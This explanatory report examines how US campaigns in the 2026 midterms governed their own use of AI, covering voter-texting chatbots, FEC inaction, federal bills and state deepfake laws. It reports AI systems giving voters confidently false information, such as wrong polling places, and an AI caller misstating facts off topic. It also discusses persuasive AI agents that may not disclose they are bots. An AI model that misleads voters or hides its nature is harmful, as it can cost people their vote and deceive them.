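# Internal AI rules for political campaigns in the 2026 US midterms

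## The July 2026 call for campaigns to set their own AI rules

Internal AI rules are limits a political campaign sets on its own use of artificial intelligence, beyond what the law requires. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns were using AI to draft emails, make ads and text with voters, and Congress had passed no law on AI in political advertising. Tom Carroll, who runs a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, urged them that July to stop waiting for one. His short column in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, contains no figures, but it gives a fairly full list of what a campaign should demand of itself and makes an argument often missing from the debate over fake videos.

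Carroll begins with those fakes because they are the danger people find easiest to understand. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered and that realistically shows something that did not happen. An AI-generated ad is any political ad made wholly or partly with AI tools, and it need not contain a deepfake. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, an Axios report, describes both kinds in the 2026 races. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee used AI to show James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate, reading out his old social media posts. That ad contained a deepfake because Talarico never gave the reading, although the posts were real. Ads supporting Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky featured an AI-made elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, which was not realistic enough to be a deepfake.

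State legislatures have responded to the fakes, and more than 30 states had passed a law on AI in elections by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Carroll points to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the bipartisan body that serves state lawmakers and tracks these laws. In NCSL's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections*, Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024) found that most of the early laws governed images, audio or video, categories that don't include a text message answering a voter's question.

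Carroll argues that campaigns will use AI to write texts and fundraising scripts, answer voters, coordinate volunteers and shape the information that staff see. He considers drafting emails and summarising data the easy part, and voter-facing AI the harder part. Voter-facing AI exchanges messages or speech with voters in the campaign's name, and is often their first point of contact. These systems sometimes hallucinate, which means they present false statements as confidently as true ones. Carroll calls the results "confident errors that no human ever approved".

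He then compares a fabricated ad, which a candidate can disown, with a wrong answer about where to vote, whether a voter is registered or what identification she needs. He considers the wrong answer far harder to detect and far more likely to push someone out of the process. He does not explain why, but an ad is public, so opponents and reporters see what voters see. A text reply goes to one phone, and its reader asked because she did not know the answer.

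Carroll gives no example of this happening, so the passage supports a claim about which errors would go unnoticed, but not about how common they are. It also fits poorly with the end of his column, where he predicts that campaigns that mishandle AI "will reveal themselves quickly" through generic messages and evasive answers. Voters may well sense that a text is hollow, but they have no similar sense for when it gives the wrong polling place.

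### The standard and the rules

Carroll's standard is that campaigns "must take responsibility for every message sent in their name". That includes texts AI drafts and answers it gives voters. If AI summarises what voters care about, the campaign is accountable for how it interprets and uses the summary. Campaigns already sign off on their ads, mailers and fundraising appeals. He writes that AI doesn't change that responsibility but makes it easier to avoid.

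His specific rules for systems that communicate with voters come to seven:

- The system works from approved materials, meaning texts that the campaign has checked and cleared for it, and from verified public information.
- It does not invent policy positions.
- It does not give legal advice.
- It does not pull answers from the open internet.
- It creates records that campaign staff can review.
- When a question is sensitive or unexpected, it stops and passes the voter to a person (a hand-off).
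- When something goes wrong, the campaign corrects it.

A campaign that adopted this list word for word would soon have trouble with Carroll's own example, the question of what identification a voter must bring. His rules let the system answer it from verified public information but forbid legal advice. The question is about state election law, and he does not say how to distinguish public information from legal advice. He also does not say who verifies the information, or how a correction would reach a voter who has already acted on a wrong answer.

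None of the rules requires a campaign to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, or limits how hard the AI may push them towards a candidate.

### What Carroll sells

According to the note under the column, Carroll is co-founder and chief executive of Convos, which helps campaigns manage conversations with voters. The company began in March 2025 under another name, with a notice on the software site Product Hunt. In that notice, *PubSent* (2025), the company offered an agent for "gathering public sentiment" by political text message and asked people to try to break it.

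The product works much as the column recommends. Convos's other co-founder, Andrew Missey, explained in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that clients load candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details into the system. An AI agent then sends a short opening text and answers whoever replies. Carroll described it to NPR, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", one that responds within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It wanted more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that number by July. The notes to an April podcast with Carroll, Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda's *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026), also promote the product as a way to gauge the views of a targeted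 group.

Carroll's advice therefore largely describes the product he sells. A campaign that accepted it would have reason to buy a controlled system from a specialist rather than connect a general-purpose chatbot to its phone list. Convos is not the only company selling such a system. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a platform that two other firms launched in June 2026. It builds a candidate persona from the official platform, voting record and approved messaging, and routes more sensitive messages elsewhere. Several of Carroll's rules were already selling points when he published them. They may still be good rules, since a vendor has seen more of these conversations than most campaign managers, and the existing products show that the rules are technically ordinary to implement.

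Carroll's interest shows more clearly in what his column leaves out. It neither requires nor encourages campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI agent. Missey said that Convos encourages clients to disclose this in the opening text, and that the company had found anecdotally that some people talk longer when they know. Josh Justice, who runs the competing texting company Peerly, told NPR that he does not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and that campaigns should reveal the bot immediately. Peerly sells the older kind of texting, so he has a stake as well. Carroll also dismisses calls for a ban in a few lines, arguing that campaigns will use AI because "speed and scale decide elections", but he gives no evidence for that.

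Before Wisconsin's April 2026 state Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, with messages that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, roughly one in a hundred, replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The sample text the station printed identified the sender as a virtual assistant. Carroll said the assistant relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts.

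That restriction keeps a system on message, but it cannot make the message balanced. The approved materials came from a group that wanted Taylor to win, although the sponsors said the chatbot would help voters "make an informed decision". The ownership standard also applies less here than it first seems to, because Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did, and the texts did not go out in its name. Rules that a campaign writes for itself would not have covered this operation, so Defend Our Courts would have needed its own.

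### What the FEC decided in 2024

Carroll tells campaigns to set the boundaries themselves because "Washington is not going to do it for you any time soon". As evidence, he cites a decision by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to clarify that the law against fraudulent misrepresentation applies to deliberately deceptive AI content. More than 2,000 public comments followed. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners voted not to begin writing new regulations and instead adopted an interpretive rule explaining how the existing law applies (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* records a vote of 3 to 1 against new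 regulations, with 2 abstentions, then a vote of 5 to 1 for the interpretive rule and the notice closing the petition. Democratic commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed the rule as an important and bipartisan step, but they also called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in their joint statement.

The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), sets out two kinds of pretence that the law forbids. Federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently pose as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Nobody may pose as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. The FEC calls the law "technology neutral", so it covers cloned voices as well as forged signatures. The interpretive rule itself does not bind the commission or the public, and it creates no new duties.

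Both prohibitions concern who is speaking, not whether the content is true. Axios describes an ad in which Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, showed Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children. The ban on candidates posing as their rivals would not normally apply to an outside group, which is neither a candidate nor, ordinarily, a candidate's agent. The fundraising ban would apply only if the group had asked for money while claiming to act for Talarico or his party. Neither prohibition requires a label saying that AI made or altered the content.

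Voter-facing AI is even further outside the existing rules, because a campaign's own system that sends a voter to the wrong polling place does not misrepresent which campaign it speaks for. Carroll says, correctly, that the rules can still apply to deliberately deceptive AI content, but the error he worries about most is accidental.

### An agency without a quorum

In 2024 the FEC chose to apply the law to new technologies case by case, a policy it repeated in its notice *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024). Within eight months it could no longer decide cases, because resignations and Trump's removal of the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub had left the six-seat commission with fewer than the four members it needs to act. The FEC (2026) told a court that it had been without a quorum since 1 May 2025. Another resignation that October left two commissioners, both Democrats.

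The lapse covered the entire midterm year up to election day. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), citing CBS News, reported that without four members the agency could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal guidance. In the 12 months before the lapse, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. It then resolved none, and the backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. A campaign drafting internal rules could not get a binding answer from the agency if it was unsure whether some use of AI was lawful.

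In July 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, wrote to the FEC and three other parts of the federal government about AI tools that give voters inaccurate answers. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026), asked for monitoring and closer contact with the AI companies. It concerned public chatbots and did not mention the systems that campaigns run. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) opened with that request and described a regulator that could not enforce the law.

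According to the Congressional Research Service, campaign finance rules stay in effect while the FEC lacks a quorum, the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, and the commission can enforce the rules once it has a quorum again. The time limit for civil penalties is five years, so a federal campaign that broke the rules in 2026 could face a case in 2031.

By December, the FEC was close to regaining a quorum. Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, but their nominations largely stalled during the campaign. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on 1 December on a party-line vote, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of 7 December and was likely to confirm them, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*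 (Greenwood, 2026).

Even a working FEC would start with serious problems. Nearly a third of its backlog is close to the five-year limit, experienced staff have left, and its votes have often ended in partisan deadlock. It also seems unlikely to prioritize new AI regulations, since a commission with more members rejected them in 2024.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties in Congress have tried to close the gaps through legislation. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 1213 (2025), would prohibit the distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media about federal candidates. Its sponsors include the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. An earlier version cleared the Senate Rules Committee in May 2024 (Akin Gump, *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*, 2024) but went no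 further. The current bill was referred to the same committee on 31 March 2025, and LegiScan lists no action since.

Two more bills reached the House in late July 2026, too late to shape the midterms. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026, from Democrat Joseph Morelle, would require a statement in political ads whose images, audio or video come substantially from generative AI. The AI Ads Act, reintroduced by Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, would amend the misrepresentation law that the FEC interpreted in 2024. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), it would extend the current ban on damaging impersonation, which covers only candidates and their agents, to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, and would drop the requirement of damage.

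The bill that moved furthest in 2026, which is not about campaigns, would make online platforms remove deepfakes of people who had not licensed their likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

By early December none of these had become law, so Carroll's forecast held for the election he was writing about. His case is stronger than he made it, because the bills on AI in political ads deal with pictures, sound and impersonation. All of them could pass without affecting a text message that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025, in the Senate Judiciary Committee since that September, comes closer to addressing such messages, but a ban on deceptive practices would probably not cover an unintended AI error.

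The forecast is less certain after 2026. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Axios reported before the election that they wanted to require ads to disclose AI use. But their bills lapse with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and a new law would ordinarily need President Trump's signature.

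## Listing what a campaign uses AI for and ranking the risks

Carroll's rules can only govern AI systems the campaign knows about. The campaign therefore has to start by listing every task for which its staff, volunteers or vendors use AI. Each entry should name the tool, the kind of account, the data that goes in, where the output goes and who reads it first.

Managers cannot fill in this list from memory, because much AI use begins without their approval. In 2025 the Democratic-aligned venture fund Higher Ground Labs found that adoption was often "driven by individual staff experimentation", according to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*. Vendors also use AI. In a March 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), 39% of consultants said no client had asked about their use of AI in the past year (AAPC's *Artificial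 Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026)). A campaign with separate firms for mail, digital ads and fundraising has to ask each one how it uses AI.

The campaign should also ask which company's model a vendor's product runs on. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) recounts that OpenAI suspended chatbot versions of the candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. during the 2024 presidential race, and that Kennedy's returned only after his campaign switched to another provider.

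The choice between a consumer and an enterprise AI account matters most when staff use the voter file, the campaign's database of names, addresses and voting histories. Katie Harbath, who writes the newsletter Anchor Change, warns that consumer versions of AI tools often train on what users enter, while enterprise versions do not. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consultants said their firm paid for individual subscriptions, and 33% said it paid for enterprise or custom tools. In firms of five people or fewer, only 14% had enterprise or custom tools.

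### Who answered the surveys

Two surveys describe how campaign professionals used AI in 2026. The AAPC, a trade association, had two research firms survey 213 of its members online between 7 and 15 March, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. More than half of the respondents were owners or partners in their firms, so the results are weak evidence about junior campaign staff. Harbath and three fellow newsletter authors, Eric Wilson, Kyle Tharp and Amanda Elliott, ran the other survey in May and received responses from 68 campaign professionals. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports the same 68 responses.

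Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 points. This one was probably not random, since people who answer a survey about AI from writers on political technology are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues. The two surveys also differ on which party uses ChatGPT more. Harbath found it far more common among Republicans (74%) than Democrats (43%), but in the AAPC survey two months earlier it was more common among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (67%).

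FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reported in June 2026 that just 15% of consultants called generating creative content a valuable use of AI. It dated the survey to "this year", but the figure comes from the AAPC's previous, Microsoft-sponsored survey, which questioned 200 current and lapsed members in April and May 2025 (AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025)). Between the two AAPC surveys, the share using AI at least weekly rose from 59% to 83%, but creative content stayed near the bottom of the list of valuable uses, at no more than 16%.

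Harbath's survey asked what people use AI for, and 53% said ad creative. The AAPC asked for "the most valuable ways AI has helped your work", so its results don't show that few consultants make ads with AI. Someone who generates images every week may still value summaries more.

### From research to phone calls

Campaigns still use AI mostly for work that voters don't see directly. In Harbath's survey, 65% used it for research and 64% for monitoring the news. The share of AAPC consultants who named summarising research, news or transcripts among the most valuable uses rose from 24% to 37% in a year. Although 66% reported problems with accuracy or reliability, a mistake in a summary reaches voters only if somebody repeats it. For example, if a briefing lists a vote that an opponent never cast, the damage begins when the candidate mentions it in a debate.

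Some campaigns also poll simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* describes Aaru, a platform that builds AI agents to resemble the voters of a particular area. A campaign can ask the agents about a candidate or test an ad on them. Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it modelled local electorates well and was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Axios gives no comparison with actual results, and a campaign that gave up real polls would have nothing to check the simulation against. The most likely harm is that the campaign would spend money in the wrong places.

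AI-drafted emails and fundraising texts reach voters, though usually after a person has read them. In Harbath's survey, 59% of respondents used AI for drafting. Her newsletter describes a system under development in which a canvasser records a voice memo after visiting a voter. An AI agent then transcribes the memo, tags the issues the voter raised, drafts a follow-up in the candidate's voice and places it in the texting tool. The inventory should record whether anyone reads that draft before sending it. In March, 13% of AAPC consultants actively used such agents and another 26% had experimented with them.

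An ad reaches far more people than most follow-up texts, but it is a single item that a manager and a lawyer can watch before it runs. Fully AI-generated ads had become more common by August, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026).

Chat leaves much less opportunity for review. Only 18% of Harbath's respondents, about a dozen people, used AI for chatbots or automated replies to voters. By 30 October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns trying AI text conversations, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who gets a text from Convos can reply at any time for the rest of the campaign, so the voter chooses the subject and the time.

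AI phone calls were even rarer. A Republican operative told Axios in the spring that AI agents that persuade voters by phone were coming. Before the 2024 elections, the Pennsylvania congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels used an early version, a caller named Ashley from the company Civox. Swenson reported for the Associated Press, in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*, that in a test Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. Staff can't check afterwards what an AI caller said unless the system records its calls.

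### The gap between the parties

The AAPC found that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily in March 2026. Fewer than 100 consultants from each party responded, so the 15-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. But the gap was nearly the same in the 2025 survey, 44% to 28%, which makes it more believable.

The parties differ more sharply in what they make with AI. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 61% of Republicans in Harbath's survey generated images, video or audio with AI, against 25% of Democrats. The percentages imply that the survey included about 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, so these shares represent roughly 19 and 7 people. The difference is still large, and it is consistent with the New York Times finding, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms*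 (2026), that Republican campaigns and their allies produced over 80% of AI-generated ads.

In the survey, about nine Democrats (32%) and about three Republicans (10%) had a formal AI policy. Half of the Republicans and a third of all respondents had no policy at all. Harbath concludes that the campaigns producing the most AI content with the least oversight are the most likely to have something go wrong. That is plausible, but the survey did not cover errors or whether anyone followed the policies.

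The gap has several possible explanations. Axios reports that many Democratic operatives worry about privacy and their jobs, and the Democratic National Committee restricts which chatbots its staff may use. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Wilson, a Republican strategist and one of the survey's organisers, pointed to AI's environmental footprint and its effect on unions. Still, more Democrats than Republicans used AI for research in Harbath's survey, and 86% of Democrats thought it would soon be essential to staying competitive, compared with 65% of Republicans. The New York Times reported in late June that both parties were rushing to adopt AI, according to Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026).

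Both parties probably use AI in ways that nobody has reported. Texting vendors told NPR that their clients were not keen on publicity. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the extent of the 2016 Trump campaign's digital advertising, including its work with Cambridge Analytica, became clear only in retrospect.

### Four questions for ranking the uses

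Once the inventory exists, a campaign has to decide which uses need strict rules. Distance from the voter is a rough guide, but four questions give a better ranking:

- How many voters does the use reach?
- How bad would an error be?
- Would anyone notice it?
- Could the campaign undo it?

Engineers rank possible faults in much the same way, though they usually add an estimate of how often each fault occurs. A campaign rarely knows how often a new tool makes each kind of error, so it needs a provisional ranking until it has tested the tool.

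A campaign can rank its AI uses more usefully by first identifying those where a serious error would go unnoticed and could not be undone, then ranking those by reach. Adding up scores for each answer would mislead, because a mass email would rank high on reach alone.

A hypothetical statewide campaign holds 40,000 AI text conversations with voters in its last 30 days, about 1,300 a day. No staff member reads the replies before they go out. If one conversation in ten includes a question about how, when or where to vote, that is 4,000 conversations. The campaign also sends AI-drafted fundraising emails to 300,000 supporters after an editor has read them. It runs an AI-generated ad that contains no deepfake, tests messages on simulated voters and uses a chatbot to summarise the news. A staff member has pasted part of the voter file into a personal chatbot account.

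This would have been a large operation for 2026. The texting firm Vector Political told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Defend Our Courts held roughly one conversation per hundred texts in Wisconsin. At that rate, the invented campaign would have to send about 4 million texts to hold 40,000 conversations. But Vector also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, in which case the campaign would need to text 400,000 to 800,000 people.

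| Use | Voters reached | A bad error | Would anyone notice? | Could the campaign undo it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed text answers about voting | About 4,000 | A voter misses a deadline or goes to the wrong place | Rarely | Not after the deadline | Highest |
| Voter file in a personal chatbot account | Everyone in the pasted part | Personal data leaves the campaign's control | Rarely | Probably not | High |
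| Unreviewed text answers about the candidate | Up to 40,000 | The system invents a promise | If a voter shares it | Partly, with a follow-up text | High |
| AI-generated ad | Hundreds of thousands | The ad misleads voters about an opponent | Yes, opponents and reporters would | Partly, by withdrawing it | Medium |
| Simulated voters | None directly | The campaign spends money in the wrong places | Seldom before election day | Only until it spends the money | Medium |
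| Fundraising email with an editor | 300,000 | The email contains a false claim | Usually, before sending | Mostly, with a correction | Low |
| News summaries | None directly | The candidate repeats a false claim | If staff check the source | Yes, until someone repeats it | Low |

The fundraising email ranks near the bottom for risk, even though it reaches 75 times as many people as the answers about voting. One editor can read it in a few minutes, and any error she catches is fixed for all 300,000 recipients. If she misses one, supporters or reporters may point it out, and the campaign can send a correction to the same list.

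Reviewing 1,300 conversations a day in the same way would take over 40 hours at two minutes each, and replies could no longer arrive within seconds. If the system gives a wrong answer about voting in one per cent of the 4,000 conversations, 40 voters receive false information. That would rarely decide a statewide race, but any of the 40 could lose the chance to vote. The errors may also be systematic. If the approved materials contain the wrong registration deadline, for example, the system may repeat it to everyone who asks. Staff could correct that mistake in one place if they found it in time.

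Ranking AI uses only by how directly they reach voters misses some serious risks. Pasting the voter file into a chatbot is an internal task, but it can expose the data of more people than the texting system reaches, and those people would have no way of knowing.

Each rank depends on both the tool and how the campaign uses it. The fundraising email would rank higher if the editor stopped reading it, and the answers about voting would rank lower if the system sent only a link to the state election office. Timing also affects the rank. The campaign has weeks to correct a wrong polling place given on the first of the 30 days, but only a few hours if the same answer goes out on the afternoon of election day.

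## Checking a message against state deepfake laws

State legislators have paid more attention to AI-generated ads than to anything else in the invented campaign's inventory. The state, the date and what the ad shows determine whether a campaign has to label such an ad, or may run it at all. The legal check therefore begins with whether the state has a deepfake law.

NCSL keeps a list of these laws. California and Texas passed the first ones in 2019, and MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)* put the total at nine shortly after Michigan passed its own. Hooshidary and Kuckuk counted 18 states in September 2024, and Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators the following April that the total was 23. NCSL's count had reached 31 by June 2026, according to Stefani Langehennig's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association,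 2026).

Other trackers' totals differ, partly because they counted on different days. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* lists 28 states as of 9 January 2026. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* describes Maryland as the 30th. In June, Louisiana passed a law on AI in campaign ads. The trackers also use different definitions. Ballotpedia counts laws on deepfakes in political communications generally, while Public Citizen's *Tracker* describes election deepfakes as fakes of a candidate that damage the candidate's reputation and deceive voters. A law about deepfakes of election officials would fit Ballotpedia's description better than Public Citizen's.

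In *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, Curi and Deehan (2026) counted 29 states with rules on AI ads in late August. Their count was later than NCSL's June count but two states lower, perhaps because they left out states whose laws courts had struck down. They also report that Massachusetts had no protection against election deepfakes because bills from the state House had stalled in the Senate. A campaign's own rules matter more in Massachusetts and the other states without such a law.

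### What the laws cover

According to the Kansas Press Association article, 28 of the 31 states require a label on certain deepfakes. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even when labeled.

State laws differ in which media they cover, as Hooshidary and Kuckuk show. Texas's 2019 law defines a deepfake as a video, so it is unclear whether the law applies to a faked photograph or audio recording. Wisconsin's law covers audio and video, and Washington's also covers images.

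Some laws, including Michigan's, apply only to content made with AI. California's definition of "materially deceptive media" does not mention technology. It covers media that a reasonable person would take for authentic and that would give that person a fundamentally different understanding than the unaltered version would. Media edited with ordinary software could meet that definition. Idaho and Washington refer to "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". Generative adversarial networks are one method of producing images, and Hooshidary and Kuckuk warn that this definition may miss others, though the phrase "or other digital technology" probably covers them.

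Whether a deepfake law covers the ad in which James Talarico appeared to read out his old posts depends on the state. Minnesota's law covers realistic depictions of speech or conduct that the person did not engage in, and Talarico never gave that reading. California's definition might not cover the ad, because the posts were real and a viewer who read them in print would learn much the same thing. In Texas, where Talarico was running, the ad appeared in March, months before the law's 30-day window for the November election.

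The laws also differ in what the sender has to know and intend. Minnesota's 2023 law covers anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake and who intends to injure a candidate or influence an election (quoted in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Eighth Circuit, 2026). Texas requires intent to deceive as well as intent to injure a candidate or influence the result (Powers Gardner and Cleland, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, 2026). A campaign that reposts a supporter's clip without checking it therefore faces less legal risk in Texas than in Minnesota, where a prosecutor could argue under the 2023 wording that its staff should have recognised the fake.

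Maryland is one of only three states that ban deepfakes outright, but its ban may not cover a typical attack ad. The law applies to people who act knowingly or recklessly. Unusually, it also requires that the deepfake cause, or the sender intend, harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and it does not define that harm. According to the Kansas Press Association article, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically break the law.

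A campaign cannot pass its liability to a vendor. Minnesota's law covers a person who distributes a deepfake or contracts to have one distributed, so it can apply to both the campaign and the firm it hired. Wisconsin protects broadcasters and online platforms from damages if they did not create the content, but this protection does not cover a campaign that did.

Many of the laws apply only during a window before an election, typically 60 to 120 days according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The window is 30 days in Texas and 90 in Arizona, while Washington requires labels all year. Minnesota's window was originally the 90 days before an election. In 2024 its legislators added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts.

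The wording of the label also varies. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". The label on a June 2026 ad in Michigan said that the video was "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech and conduct that did not occur", according to *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026). A campaign that copied California's label into a Michigan ad would disclose that it used AI but omit the more important fact that the events shown never happened.

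Utah and Colorado require metadata in addition to a visible label. Metadata is information inside the file that records who created the content, when, and with which program. Staff have to make sure that editing or exporting the file does not remove it.

Some state deepfake laws include exceptions to protect free speech. New York's exempts satire and parody. Minnesota's has no such exception, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers are challenging the law. The case concerns a video by Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies online, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice spoke words she never said. The Eighth Circuit held that the video did not meet Minnesota's definition of a deepfake when Kohls posted it, because he had labelled it as parody. But the law arguably did apply to the state legislator Mary Franson when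 she shared a copy of the same video that Elon Musk had posted without the label.

Penalties range from small fines to prison and loss of office. Michigan's fine for a first violation is $500, and Utah's is $1,000 per violation. Colorado can set its civil penalty at 10% of what the sender spent promoting the deepfake, which would be $50,000 for a $500,000 ad purchase. The maximum prison sentence is one year in Texas, two in Louisiana and five in Maryland. In Minnesota, a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or the office.

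For most campaigns, an opponent's lawsuit is probably a more immediate danger than prison. Candidates in most of the states that Hooshidary and Kuckuk reviewed can ask a court to stop further publication. A campaign that loses such a case in October can no longer run the ad, and it also loses the money it spent on the ad and several days of news coverage.

### One altered video in four states

Suppose a campaign for state office alters real footage so that its opponent appears to promise to close a county hospital. He never made that promise and did not consent to the alteration. The video looks real, and the staff who release it know it is fake and want it to lose him votes. They publish it without a label on 26 July 2026, 100 days before the general election, and again on 4 October, 30 days before.

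| State | 26 July (100 days before) | 4 October (30 days before) |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Outside the window | Probably a crime |
| Minnesota | Probably a crime, because of the August primary | Probably a crime |
| Montana | Outside the window | Unlawful without a label |
| Washington | Unlawful without a label | Unlawful without a label |

Texas's deepfake law does not prohibit the July release. The October release falls on the first day of the window, so the campaign could have avoided the ban by publishing a day earlier.

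Counting back from November gives the wrong answer in Minnesota. The state held its primary on 11 August, so people were already casting absentee ballots on 26 July. The campaign might argue that it was trying to influence only the November result, but the 2023 law refers only to "an election". Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, evidently took the primary into account when he labelled the ad that Hermani describes. He published it almost five months before the general election.

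Montana's window is the 60 days before the election, according to KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), so it opened on 4 September. A federal judge blocked the law later that month, but only for the people who had sued, so this campaign would still have needed a label. Washington's law applies regardless of the date.

A label would make the video lawful in Washington, and in Montana if it had the right wording. In Texas and Minnesota, a label is not a defence in itself, but it could help. Texas prosecutors must prove intent to deceive, which is harder if the video opens with a clear statement that the opponent never said these words. Minnesota's definition requires that a reasonable person would believe the depiction. The judges accepted Kohls's parody label on that point but did not decide whether a plain AI label would have the same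 effect. A small line of text at the end would be much weaker evidence in either state.

The July video also stays online unless the campaign takes it down. A lawyer in each state would need to determine whether leaving it up after that state's window opens counts as distributing it. Paying to promote it again probably counts.

Whether a law applies can depend on the office as well as the date. Louisiana's law excludes candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require a label on a fake video of someone running for Congress. A party committee that wants to use one video in several races has to repeat the whole check for each race.

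### A wrong polling place under the same laws

The result is very different in Tom Carroll's hardest case, where a chatbot sends a voter to the wrong polling place. Suppose a voter texts the campaign's AI system on 30 October to ask where to vote, and it names a school that stopped being a polling place two years ago.

Texas's deepfake law covers only video. The laws in Michigan, Montana and Washington cover misleading depictions, and a line of text containing an address doesn't depict anybody. Minnesota's broader definition includes "any technological representation of speech or conduct", so someone could argue that it covers texts in which an AI system writes as the candidate. But Minnesota's law applies only if the person depicted did not consent, and a candidate whose own campaign runs the system presumably did.

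Moving the conversation to the phone would change little, and the address would still be wrong. An AI caller with an invented voice does not imitate a real person, and a candidate who lets the campaign clone her voice has consented to its use.

Maryland comes closest to dealing with the error. Its top election administrator must publicly correct misinformation about voting procedures when it is credibly reported, and can ask a court to order its removal. However, someone first has to notice the wrong address and report it. Removal doesn't help a voter who has already read the text, and according to the Kansas Press Association article, a correction may not reach voters before they vote.

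Laws against deceiving voters about how to vote seem a better fit, since many of them apply to any medium. Minnesota has one, separate from its deepfake law. According to the text in Libertarian Guide's *Court Upholds Ban on Knowing Falsehoods About Voting Mechanics and Voter Eligibility*, it covers information that someone transmits "by any means" within 60 days of an election, including the time and place of voting. It applies only if the sender knows the information is materially false and intends to stop another person from voting.

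The chatbot's answer meets the conditions on timing and subject but not those on knowledge and intent. Nobody at the campaign knew that the address was wrong, and the campaign wanted the voter to vote. If a county official reported the error and staff left the chatbot running, they would know that its later answers were false. A prosecutor would still have to prove that they meant to keep people from voting.

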